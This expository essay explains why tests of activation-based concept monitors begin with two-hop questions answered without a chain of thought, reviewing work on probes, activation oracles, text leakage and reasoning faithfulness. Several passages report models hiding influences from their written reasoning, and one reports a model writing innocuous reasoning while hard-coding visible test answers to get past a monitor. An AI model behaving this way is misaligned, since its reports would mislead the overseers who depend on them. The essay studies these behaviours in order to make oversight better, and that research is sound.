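# Why research on monitoring a model's internal concepts starts with tasks done in a single forward pass

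## Forward passes, written reasoning and concept monitors

A concept monitor reads a language model's activations, the vectors that the network computes between input and output, and reports which concept the model is representing. Much of the interest in such monitors comes from AI safety. People commonly oversee a language model by reading its text, including any chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this kind of oversight, but warn that a chain of thought can look benign if the model does the harmful part of its reasoning in activations. A concept monitor could detect such hidden reasoning if its reports are accurate.

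To test whether they are right, several research groups have used short factual puzzles with a hidden middle step, which the model must answer immediately, without written reasoning. These puzzles bear little resemblance to dangerous tasks, but researchers use them because of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### From a question to the next token

One example is the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The engineer Nikola Tesla was born on 10 July 1856 and died on 7 January 1943, aged 86, and element 86 is radon. The obvious way to reach the answer is to work out the number 86 first, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

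Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Software first splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

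Each layer consists of an MLP and attention. The MLP works on each position separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at every position *j* ≤ *i*, and turns the scores into weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the residual stream at position *i*. A head at the word "died" can thus retrieve information that lower layers wrote at the word "Tesla".

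After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. A forward pass is one run of the layers over the input, ending in a prediction of the next token.

To generate more text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. It does not need to recompute the earlier positions, because no position reads from a later one. The keys and values at "Tesla", for example, stay the same however much text follows. The software stores them in the KV cache, and later positions read them from there.

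The cache carries information forward through the text, but only from lower layers to higher ones, because each layer computes its keys and values from what the layers below it have written. If layer 40 works out a useful fact at one position, layers 41 and above can use it at later positions, but the cache can't carry it to layer 10. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Once the model has written the fact down as a token, that token enters at the bottom layer like any other input.

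### Two routes to radon

The Tesla question takes two hops. A hop is one step of retrieval or computation that produces either a result the next step needs or the final answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats a relation as a function from one entity to another, so a two-hop question asks for *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)). In the paper's example, *e*₁ is the song "Superstition", *r*₁ gives its singer and *r*₂ gives that person's mother. Stevie Wonder, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity that joins the two facts. For the Tesla question, *r*₁ is age at death and *r*₂ is the element with a given atomic number. Because the first hop here produces a number, the broader word "intermediate" is more convenient. An intermediate is a value or entity that the model needs to reach the answer and that appears in neither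 the question nor the answer.

A model could solve even this small example in more than one way. It might have Tesla's age at death stored as a fact, or it might subtract 1856 from 1943 to get 87, then take off a year because he died before his birthday. A model that skipped the last correction would answer francium, so a wrong answer can also hint at the intermediate result behind it.

With a chain of thought, the model might write "Tesla died at 86. The element with atomic number 86 is radon." The model runs one forward pass for each token. By the time it produces "radon", the number 86 is already part of its input, so it can use all of its layers for the second hop.

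The alternative is a no-CoT condition, in which the model must answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) switches between the two conditions with small changes to the prompt and the target answer. One of its questions about invented characters is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" In the CoT version, the prompt tells the model to answer step by step, and the target answer names the spouse, Hay, before giving the city. In the no-CoT version, the prompt tells the model to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer", and the target answer is only the city's name.

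Under the second instruction, the model never writes 86. If it uses the number at all, it does so in its activations, during the forward pass that produces "radon" (or the first piece of that word, if the vocabulary splits it). Balesni and colleagues point out that a transformer can chain two lookups in one pass only if it finds the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If the model retrieves Tesla's age in layer 20 but stores its knowledge of the periodic table in layer 10, it can't use the age to look up the element in that pass.

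A model's activations look different when it answers at once than when it writes out its steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) compares the two in DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model with 671 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about filler tokens, such as rows of dots between question and answer, but it also covers the same task without filler and with written steps. The task was a small system of equations with a known chain of intermediate values, and results were averaged over 500 examples in each condition. The researchers used the logit lens, which passes a mid-layer activation through the model's output vocabulary layer. When the model answered at once, the operands appeared at the answer position in earlier layers and the answer appeared there in later ones. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where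 the model wrote it. These averages don't show what happened on any single question, but they suggest looking for intermediate values across layers in the first case and along the text in the second.

### What a monitor takes in and gives out

A concept monitor takes a set of activations as input, usually residual-stream vectors from chosen layers and positions. For the Tesla question, these might be the vectors from the middle layers at the word "died" and at the end of the prompt. The monitor outputs something a person can read, and a good output here would be "86".

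Finding a concept in the vector takes some work, because the vector's numbers are not labeled. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect one particular number in the vector to stand for 86, so a monitor has to find the directions that represent the concepts it tracks.

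*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a recent method, the Jacobian lens, and applies it to Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the tokens the model produces now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then uses that estimate to rank the whole vocabulary for a given activation. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Other monitors produce sentences. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take activations as input and answer free-form questions about them.

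The spider example is persuasive because everyone knows which concept belongs in the unstated step, but in the uses that motivate the research, nobody knows this. The same work on Claude reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in readouts during alignment evaluations, and interprets them as the model recognising that it was in a test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour, which gives this interpretation some support. But the researchers have no independent record of what the model was representing at that moment, so they cannot check whether the readout was right.

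A test needs such a record, usually called ground truth, which here means the known correct intermediate against which a researcher scores the monitor's report. Without it, two kinds of bad report are hard to catch. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) work on both: hallucination, where the oracle invents details, and vagueness, where its answer is too generic to be false. They also find that language models are noisy judges of open-ended reports. On the Tesla question, a researcher can give no credit to "a scientist and his life" and mark "85" wrong without relying on a judge.

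Ground truth can come from a simpler question. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on one-hop questions labelled with the first token of the correct answer. Once a probe has learned to recognise an entity from these questions, researchers can use it to look for that entity as the intermediate step in a two-hop question.

This works only if the model has learned the fact. If a model has wrongly learned that Tesla died at 87, a monitor that reports "87" describes the model accurately but is marked wrong. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) addressed this by filtering TwoHopFact, Yang and colleagues' collection of 45,595 two-hop prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model. They kept a question only if the model could name the bridge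 entity when asked for it and could also answer the full question immediately, with no chain of thought. For example, one question they kept asks for the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. The model answers "Athens", and the ground truth for the monitor is "Plato". Only 5,546 questions, or 12% of the collection, passed, but the model was shown to produce both the bridge entity and the final answer for each of them.

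The model may have reached Athens without going through Plato, if it had seen *The Republic* and Athens together often enough to link them directly. Yang and colleagues expect several pathways to operate at once in a large model, from word association to two-step reasoning. The label therefore records only the intermediate answer that the question calls for, and a researcher needs further evidence that the model computed it.

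### Why the order of testing matters

Suppose a monitor reports "86" while a model works on the Tesla question. If the model has already written "Tesla died at 86", the report is correct but nearly useless as a test, because the monitor may have picked up the number from the text, where a person could read it without access to activations. The written reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer, so it may not be a reliable guide to what the monitor should have found. In the no-CoT case, the model has written nothing, so the monitor cannot copy the number from the text.

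Removing the chain of thought takes away one source of false success but leaves another, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. A monitor that is itself a language model can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, it could recover the phrase "the age at which Tesla died", supply 86 from its own knowledge, and report a number that the model under study never computed.

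A working monitor would also add the most in the no-CoT case. Bauer and colleagues concede that in many settings, reading the chain of thought can give the same insight as their oracle. They expect oracles to be particularly valuable when a model does substantial computation within a single forward pass, because that computation doesn't appear in the text.

The puzzles are small, however, and many of the tasks that worry safety researchers involve planning over long stretches of written reasoning. Finding "86" in one pass does not show that a monitor can follow a plan. Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers who want confidence in oversight of written reasoning may have to move beyond multi-hop questions and test models on realistic tasks while another model monitors their chain of thought.

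The proposal that monitors should pass single-pass tests before anyone tries them on written reasoning concerns test design, and none of these papers states it as a rule. It needs a reason for starting with questions that a model answers without writing anything, and an account of what researchers give up by starting there.

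## What written reasoning does to a monitoring test

When a model answers the Tesla question immediately, the question determines the activations, which alone determine the answer. A monitor reads the activations partway through this computation. If the monitor reports "86", either the network computed that number from the question or the monitor supplied it.

Written reasoning adds a loop to this route. The question determines the activations, which produce the words "Tesla died at 86". The network then takes those words as input, which changes the activations at every later position, and these produce "radon". The original route also remains, because later positions can still attend to the cached keys and values at "Tesla". An experimenter who sees "radon" doesn't know how much the answer depended on the written number and how much on activations that never became text.

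In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) draw a similar diagram that splits the model's reasoning into the written chain of thought, *Z*ₜ, and a latent activation path, *Z*ₗ. The prompt *X* feeds both, and both feed the output. The diagram leaves out how *Z*ₜ and *Z*ₗ affect each other. That matters a great deal when testing a monitor that reads activations, because the activations carry information from the written text. The labels used to score the monitor often come from that text as well.

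### The text inside the activations

Suppose the model has written "Tesla died at 86. The element with atomic number" and the monitor reads the residual stream at the word "number". An attention head can fetch 86 from a few words earlier, but a text search would find it too. If the transcript also contained 1856 and 1943, the search would return all three numbers without showing which one mattered, but anyone reading the sentence would know.

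The activations contain the full text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different input sequences to different sequences of activations, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. One could therefore build a "concept monitor" that recovers the text with their algorithm and gives it to an ordinary language model. On written reasoning, this monitor would score as well as that language model does when given the transcript directly, but it would reveal nothing about the network's computation.

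In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) examined whether existing monitors work this way. They tested released activation oracles, mostly on Qwen 3 32B, an open-weights model. In about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples, the oracles had to produce the words before or after a given position, which trained them to recover text.

One experiment kept the text fixed and varied whether the model had the information it needed. It used 25 pairs of problems, with one version complete and the other missing something. For example, a question about a swimming pool might give its length and width, or only its floor area. The test used 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally in the model's solutions to both versions. Each fragment had the same tokens in both versions, but the underlying activations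 differed. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

Another experiment did the reverse, changing the earlier reasoning while keeping the probed tokens the same. In one problem, the model was using an algebraic identity to verify that 17 × 23 = 391, and the researchers edited the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead. The oracle read only the tokens ". Wait,". Its answer correctly changed from algebra to digits, but the phrase "units digit" appeared immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited cases, every correct update restated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. The sample is small, and many other edits were unusable because the model stopped backtracking or backtracked for an unrelated reason.

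The oracles were also better at recovering earlier tokens in a chain of thought than at predicting later ones. For the previous tokens, an oracle scored about 45% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a language model that saw only the text of the probed segment scored 19.5%. For the next tokens, the oracle scored about 38% and the language model 29.8%.

Bauer and colleagues report a more favourable result. They argue that experimenters handicap an oracle by giving it too few activations. On a backtracking task with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than Qwen3-8B did when answering the same question from the full text. An oracle that only reconstructed text should have had trouble doing that, although training on a million questions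 about activations may also have made it better at answering such questions in general.

### What the monitor has to add

The important test is whether the activations provide information about the intermediate that the text doesn't, and comparing the oracle with a reader of the full text addresses this. Finding 86 in an activation isn't enough to show that they do. A monitor with the activations must do better than a reader who has only the question and whatever the model has written so far.

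Anwar and colleagues put a ceiling on the possible improvement. Let *Y* be the property to be detected, and let Acc stand for the accuracy of an ideal monitor with the listed inputs. Then

0 ≤ Acc(*X*, *Z*ₜ, *Z*ₗ) − Acc(*X*, *Z*ₜ) ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z*ₗ | *X*, *Z*ₜ)).

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about *Y* for someone who has already seen the prompt and the text. If it is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the activations can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. Anwar and colleagues consider properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, but the proof also holds if *Y* is the intermediate. If the model has written "Tesla died at 86" and did use that number, a reader of the text has no uncertainty left about *Y*, so the activations cannot add any accuracy.

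In a real network, the ceiling would be zero even if *Y* were hard to guess from the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that in models of this type, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. With the weights fixed, someone with unlimited time could recompute every activation from the transcript. An ideal reader of the text therefore never needs the activations, whether or not the model writes a chain of thought.

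Actual readers are not ideal, and Anwar and colleagues discuss a measure that takes this into account, which they use to compare monitors of written reasoning with monitors of outputs. It asks how much an extra input improves the best predictor within a limited class. Applied to activations, the measure would be

gain = (lowest loss using *X* and *Z*ₜ) − (lowest loss using *X*, *Z*ₜ and *Z*ₗ),

where loss is a penalty for inaccurate predictions and both predictors come from the same class, for instance the same language model with the same amount of training. After the model writes "86", the first loss is already close to zero, so even a perfect monitor shows no gain. If the model writes nothing and the text reader doesn't know when Tesla died, the first loss is large, and a monitor that reads 86 from the activations has something to add.

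### Labels taken from the reasoning

A monitor's report also has to be scored against a correct answer. With written reasoning, the obvious source of that answer is the reasoning itself, and Bauer and colleagues used it to train their oracle. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split each chain of thought into a beginning and a continuation and write a question about the continuation. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the beginning but plausibly answerable from its activations, which is a sensible guard against text leakage. However, the correct answer still comes from what the model went on to write. That is fine for training an oracle to predict the continuation, but if the oracle is supposed to report what the model was thinking, the answer is reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning is faithful.

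Suppose, in the Tesla case, that the model writes "1943 − 1856 = 87, but he died before his birthday, so 86." The monitor reports "86" before the subtraction starts and never reports "87". The monitor may have missed the subtraction, or the model may have memorised Tesla's age at death and written out a subtraction because worked answers in its training data look like that. Scoring the monitor against the text would mark it wrong in both cases, and the experimenter has no way to tell whether the monitor's report or the written reasoning is mistaken about the computation.

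Researchers have collected evidence of such mismatches for several years, mostly by planting a known influence in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to the examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Brauer and colleagues describe the rates in that work as often below 20% in individual settings and much higher in others. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit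 the hints for reward, the model said it was doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weights reasoning models with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that gave the user's opinion 53.9% of the time. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is also difficult. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

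Planted hints are artificial, and omitting one from the reasoning is different from misstating an intermediate value. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, come closer to the Tesla case. They wrote 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and the reverse, so that exactly one answer in each pair is yes. They sampled ten chains of thought per question from each of 15 frontier models. They called a pair unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that group of questions, and the error went in the same direction.

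When asked the river question in one direction, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When the places were swapped, it dropped that argument, said it was meaningless to compare places on different continents, and answered no again. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two answers. The release date plays the same role in these arguments as Tesla's age. An experimenter who used the written date as the label would be using a value that seems to have followed from the answer.

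The rates in this study were much lower than in the hint experiments. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 13.49%, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a short thinking budget, had 0.04%, or two pairs. The criteria were strict, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient for the text to match the internal computation, so a low rate does not show that the labels are correct. They also concede that a change of wording might simply lead a model to recall different facts. However, using probes, they found that the leaning towards yes or no was already partly present in the activations before the reasoning began.

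Training can make a model's written reasoning an even less accurate account of its computation. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming tasks and showed it two of the three tests for each. They rewarded it for passing the visible tests and for writing reasoning that a language model acting as a monitor did not flag. In one task, the program had to remove nested items from a list. The model wrote that it would go through the items and skip any nested one, but its program recognised the two visible test inputs and returned their answers. The monitor's accuracy was 28% under this training, compared with 92% when the model was rewarded only for passing the tests. Anyone can catch this discrepancy by running the program, but there is no such program to run for an intermediate value like 86.

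OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor was. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

Written reasoning can also lag behind the model's computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model's choice among four options could be predicted. They compared probes trained on the model's activations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, the probes identified DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer far earlier than Gemini did. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.012, against 0.417 on MMLU-Redux,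 so the model seems to have needed the written reasoning to answer the harder questions.

Some of the gap on easy questions may come from the reader's instructions. It had to reply "N/A" unless the partial reasoning was enough to show the model's answer, which discouraged it from working out the question itself. A text reader free to guess might have done better, and by the previous section's standard, that reader is the right baseline. But the instruction doesn't easily explain the contrast between easy and hard questions, since it was the same for both.

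Written reasoning is often accurate, and perhaps mostly accurate on tasks the model can't do without it. But its error rate varies from a fraction of a percent to well over half, depending on the model, the task and the definition of faithfulness. So someone testing a monitor has no standard correction to apply to labels taken from the text, and a reliable label matters most when the monitor and the text disagree.

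### Labels from a second run

Researchers can label what influenced a model's answer without trusting its written reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, ran every question twice, once with a remark that gave the user's suggested answer and once without it. If adding the remark changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they recorded that the model had relied on the remark. The monitor saw only the run with the remark and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

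The suggested answer was always correct, to limit leakage. A model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself, so if the suggestions had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by checking whether the model's answer matched the suggestion. When the suggestion is correct, a match is ambiguous because the model might have reached that answer anyway.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion parameters to exploit suggestions. The version that answered maths problems without reasoning was right 25% of the time without the suggestion and 99.6% of the time with it. Probes on the activations at the answer were the most consistently good monitors. Monitors that read the written reasoning could match them on maths problems, where the working would lead to one number and the model would answer with another. Written reasoning helped monitors less on commonsense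 questions, where many lines of argument can support the same answer.

This answers part of the complaint about labels, but the second run shows only whether one part of the input affected the answer. It doesn't identify the intermediate. If we replaced Tesla with somebody who died at 79 and the answer changed from radon to gold, we would know that the answer depends on the person, but not whether the model used the person's age to reach it.

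### Reading just before a step

One good objection to the leakage argument is that researchers could perhaps leave the chain of thought in place and read the activations one token early. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so those just before the model writes "86" cannot contain a copy of the written number. Brauer and colleagues found that intermediate values do appear at exactly those positions.

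This prevents the monitor from copying "86" out of the transcript, but it makes the task too easy in another way. The model uses the activations at that position to predict the next token, which is "86". In the final layer, the logit lens performs the same calculation that the model uses to produce its output, so it returns "86" whenever the model is about to write "86". Letting the model run for one more token would reveal as much. When the model must answer immediately, the next token is "radon" (or a piece of it), so a monitor that reports "86" has found something other than the upcoming word.

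A reader can also work out the number from the earlier text before the model writes it, for example when the transcript already reads "1943 − 1856 = 87, less one year is". Jakkli and colleagues ran into this problem in their main backtracking experiment, even though they had tried to avoid it by choosing points where the preceding text didn't make it obvious why the model was about to change course. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300, once they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, without the activations.

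A monitoring test also has to read the model at the right position. Brauer and colleagues gave the model worked examples in a fixed format so that each written step would fall in the same place every time. Ordinary reasoning is less regular, and Boppana and colleagues' results on recall questions suggest that a model may settle on an answer long before writing it down. Just before a written step, the model prepares to state the value, but it may have computed that value at an earlier position.

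An experimenter could go further by cutting off the reasoning before the step and requiring an immediate answer. Boppana and colleagues checked their probes this way, stopping the model partway through its reasoning and prompting it to choose an option. If the model is stopped before it has written anything about Tesla's age and is immediately asked for the element, it has to use the age without writing it down. This is a sound test, but it amounts to a no-CoT question with a longer prompt, which is the design the objection was meant to replace.

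### What removing the text leaves in place

When the model answers immediately, there is no written copy of "86", and the label doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its reasoning. Weak monitors are also easier to detect. Jakkli and colleagues gave their oracle activations from arithmetic problems that the model had to answer without reasoning, and asked it for the coming answer. It kept returning the same few numbers. "10" and "12" appeared for every problem, including those whose correct answers were 138 and −8369. They say they didn't check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's alternatives.

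The prompt can leak the intermediate too. A question that mentions Tesla's dates of birth and death practically gives his age. A list of answer options might also reveal it, or a worked example earlier in the prompt that happens to use the same number. These leaks are easy to fix once noticed.

A monitor that recovers the question and answers it from its own knowledge is harder to deal with. Jakkli and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked oracles about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts, and on some topics the oracle revealed more without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of the work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. For the Tesla question, this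 would mean giving the oracle the question alone. If it still outputs "86", its correct reports are not evidence that it read the model's activations. Invented facts like those of Balesni and colleagues would help if the experimenter builds the monitor from a copy of the model that never learned them.

The answer can also reveal the intermediate. At the last position, the late layers already encode the answer "radon". Radon has only one atomic number, so a monitor that detects "radon" can infer 86. The question about the author of *The Republic* is less prone to this, because "Athens" alone doesn't identify Plato. To avoid the problem, experimenters can read earlier layers, before the answer becomes visible, or choose questions where many intermediates lead to the same answer.

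Even with these precautions, the model may skip the intermediate step, and an accurate monitor would then report nothing and be marked wrong. Removing the chain of thought could even make this more common among the questions left after filtering. A model that can't complete two lookups in one pass will get most two-hop questions wrong, and the ones it gets right are more likely to be answerable by a shortcut.

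## How to show that the model computed the intermediate

A model that answers "radon" with no visible reasoning may not have computed 86 in its activations. The question and its answer may have appeared together in the training data, or Tesla and radon may have appeared in the same documents often enough for the model to associate them. The model may have guessed an element, or it may have written out its reasoning in text that the company running it doesn't return. If the model never computed 86, a researcher who trusts that label will wrongly give a monitor credit for reporting it.

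The Tesla question comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, for which Greenblatt built a set of chained questions from real facts and took several precautions against these problems.

### Asking about each hop alone

The simplest check is to ask the two halves of a chained question separately, such as "At what age did Tesla die?" and "What element has atomic number 86?" Greenblatt did this with Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly. When it could reason first, it answered 96.8% of the chained questions correctly, and its errors looked like real mistakes rather than faults in the questions. So when this model fails without written reasoning, missing knowledge is rarely the cause.

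A model can answer both single questions correctly and still answer the two-hop question from an association, so a correct answer doesn't show that it combined the two facts. Some questions also have fewer hops than they seem to. Greenblatt's example is "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" Texts so often use "17th US president" to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which leaves only one fact to look up.

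Guessing is easier to control for. Greenblatt chose question templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and he applied the same limit to the intermediate values. On the Tesla question, a model that ignored the name and picked a random age between 60 and 90 would name the right element about 3% of the time. Researchers can also delete the name. If the model still answers radon when the question mentions only "the age at which he died", its answer doesn't depend on Tesla.

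### Entities that appear together

Models are more likely to memorise whole questions once a test is public. Greenblatt removed one of his datasets from the public code and asked readers not to post copies. The Tesla question is now on the web, so recent training text may include discussions of it.

An association between the first entity and the answer is more common and harder to spot. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But a model that associates Johansson with the United States can give the same answer without representing 1984.

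Their dataset, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together during training. They also tried prompts with part of the question missing, to find answers that a model could guess, and threw out responses in which the model reasoned in text. This left 7,232 questions, on which they tested 41 models. Their measure, latent composability, counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts:

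latent composability = (correct two-hop answers with no written intermediate) / (questions whose two facts the model knows).

The best models reached about 80% when the intermediate was a country and about 5% when it was a year. Over the whole dataset they reached about 8%, compared with 92.8% with a chain of thought. The 80% therefore applies to at most about a tenth of the questions, since a larger share would have raised the overall figure. The Tesla question, whose intermediate is a number, looks more like the year questions.

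These results are out of date, since they come from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most of Greenblatt's questions the intermediate answer is a number, and recent models answer a good share of them without writing out their reasoning. The warning about datasets is less dated. By the SOCRATES criteria, 85% of the questions in an older two-hop set were prone to shortcuts.

Researchers outside AI companies can't filter questions for most commercial models because they can't search the training text. Balesni and colleagues argue that filtering at this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorisation. Filtering also removes good questions, because two names can appear on the same page without the model learning to go directly from one to the other.

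### Facts that no document contains

Balesni and colleagues avoided the search problem by making up the facts. They generated 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth, and fine-tuned models on them, with 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 of the chains, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop questions, with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and they held back the two-hop questions for the test.

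The researchers ran this on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Every model learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when it wrote out its reasoning. Without writing it out, every model scored at chance. The researchers also looked for partial success in the two open-weights models by measuring the loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. The loss on the correct city was nearly the same as the loss on a city taken from another question, so there was no sign of partial success.

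Two attempts to help Llama failed. In one, the researchers trained the facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 and the facts about cities into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would find them in the right order. They had reasoned that if order were the only obstacle, accuracy would already be near 50%, because chance alone would put about half of the fact pairs in the right order. In the other, they added a training signal at layer 10 that pushed the activations towards the spouse's name. The model learned to produce the name on training questions, but not on new ones.

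The model did answer some two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps when both facts about a person appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and the city of Showing also teaches a direct link from Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. The model also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained both facts, among ten unrelated chains in random order. It then didn't need to retrieve either fact from its weights, and attention could reach both at once.

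The most convincing success joined an invented fact to a real one. The researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts connecting fictional people to real things, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. In one dataset, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, so the researchers could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. No document connects her to Odersky, which rules out both a memorised answer and an association between the two names.

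The models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, or roughly 30% of those where they knew both facts. Their loss on the correct answers was also well below their loss on random answers. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, and for questions like the one about Scala it is hard to see another explanation.

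Invented names can still hint at the facts attached to them. Another of their examples makes Finland Nadia's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might get Finland from the name and not from the fine-tuning. The experiment also tests only an invented fact followed by a real one, not the reverse order. The November 2025 version of the paper nevertheless concludes that models can compose two separately learned facts as long as pretraining supplied one of them.

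### Making sure that the model wrote nothing

A model may ignore an instruction to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier post, Greenblatt told models to give "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". With Anthropic's models, he also prefilled the reply, starting it with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue from there. In the later work on chained questions, a reply such as "The element with atomic number 86 is radon" would count as wrong, because the model would have written the intermediate before the answer.

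Reasoning is harder to rule out in models that have it built in. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt combined a prefill with 20 worked examples, which made the model reason much less often. He also limited responses to 20 tokens and marked a response as incorrect if any reasoning came back with it. The service that relayed his requests might still have failed to pass on some reasoning, but the model stayed near chance on the longest chains, where hidden reasoning would have helped most, and raising the token limit barely changed its performance. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%.

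With an open-weights model, researchers can rule out hidden reasoning text by putting the markers that open and close the reasoning section into the prompt with nothing between them. The model then goes straight to its answer, and researchers can check that it generated no tokens first. Testing a concept monitor requires access to the model's activations, and anyone with that access can normally see every token too. Hidden text is a bigger problem when researchers use results from closed models to decide which questions a model can answer in one pass.

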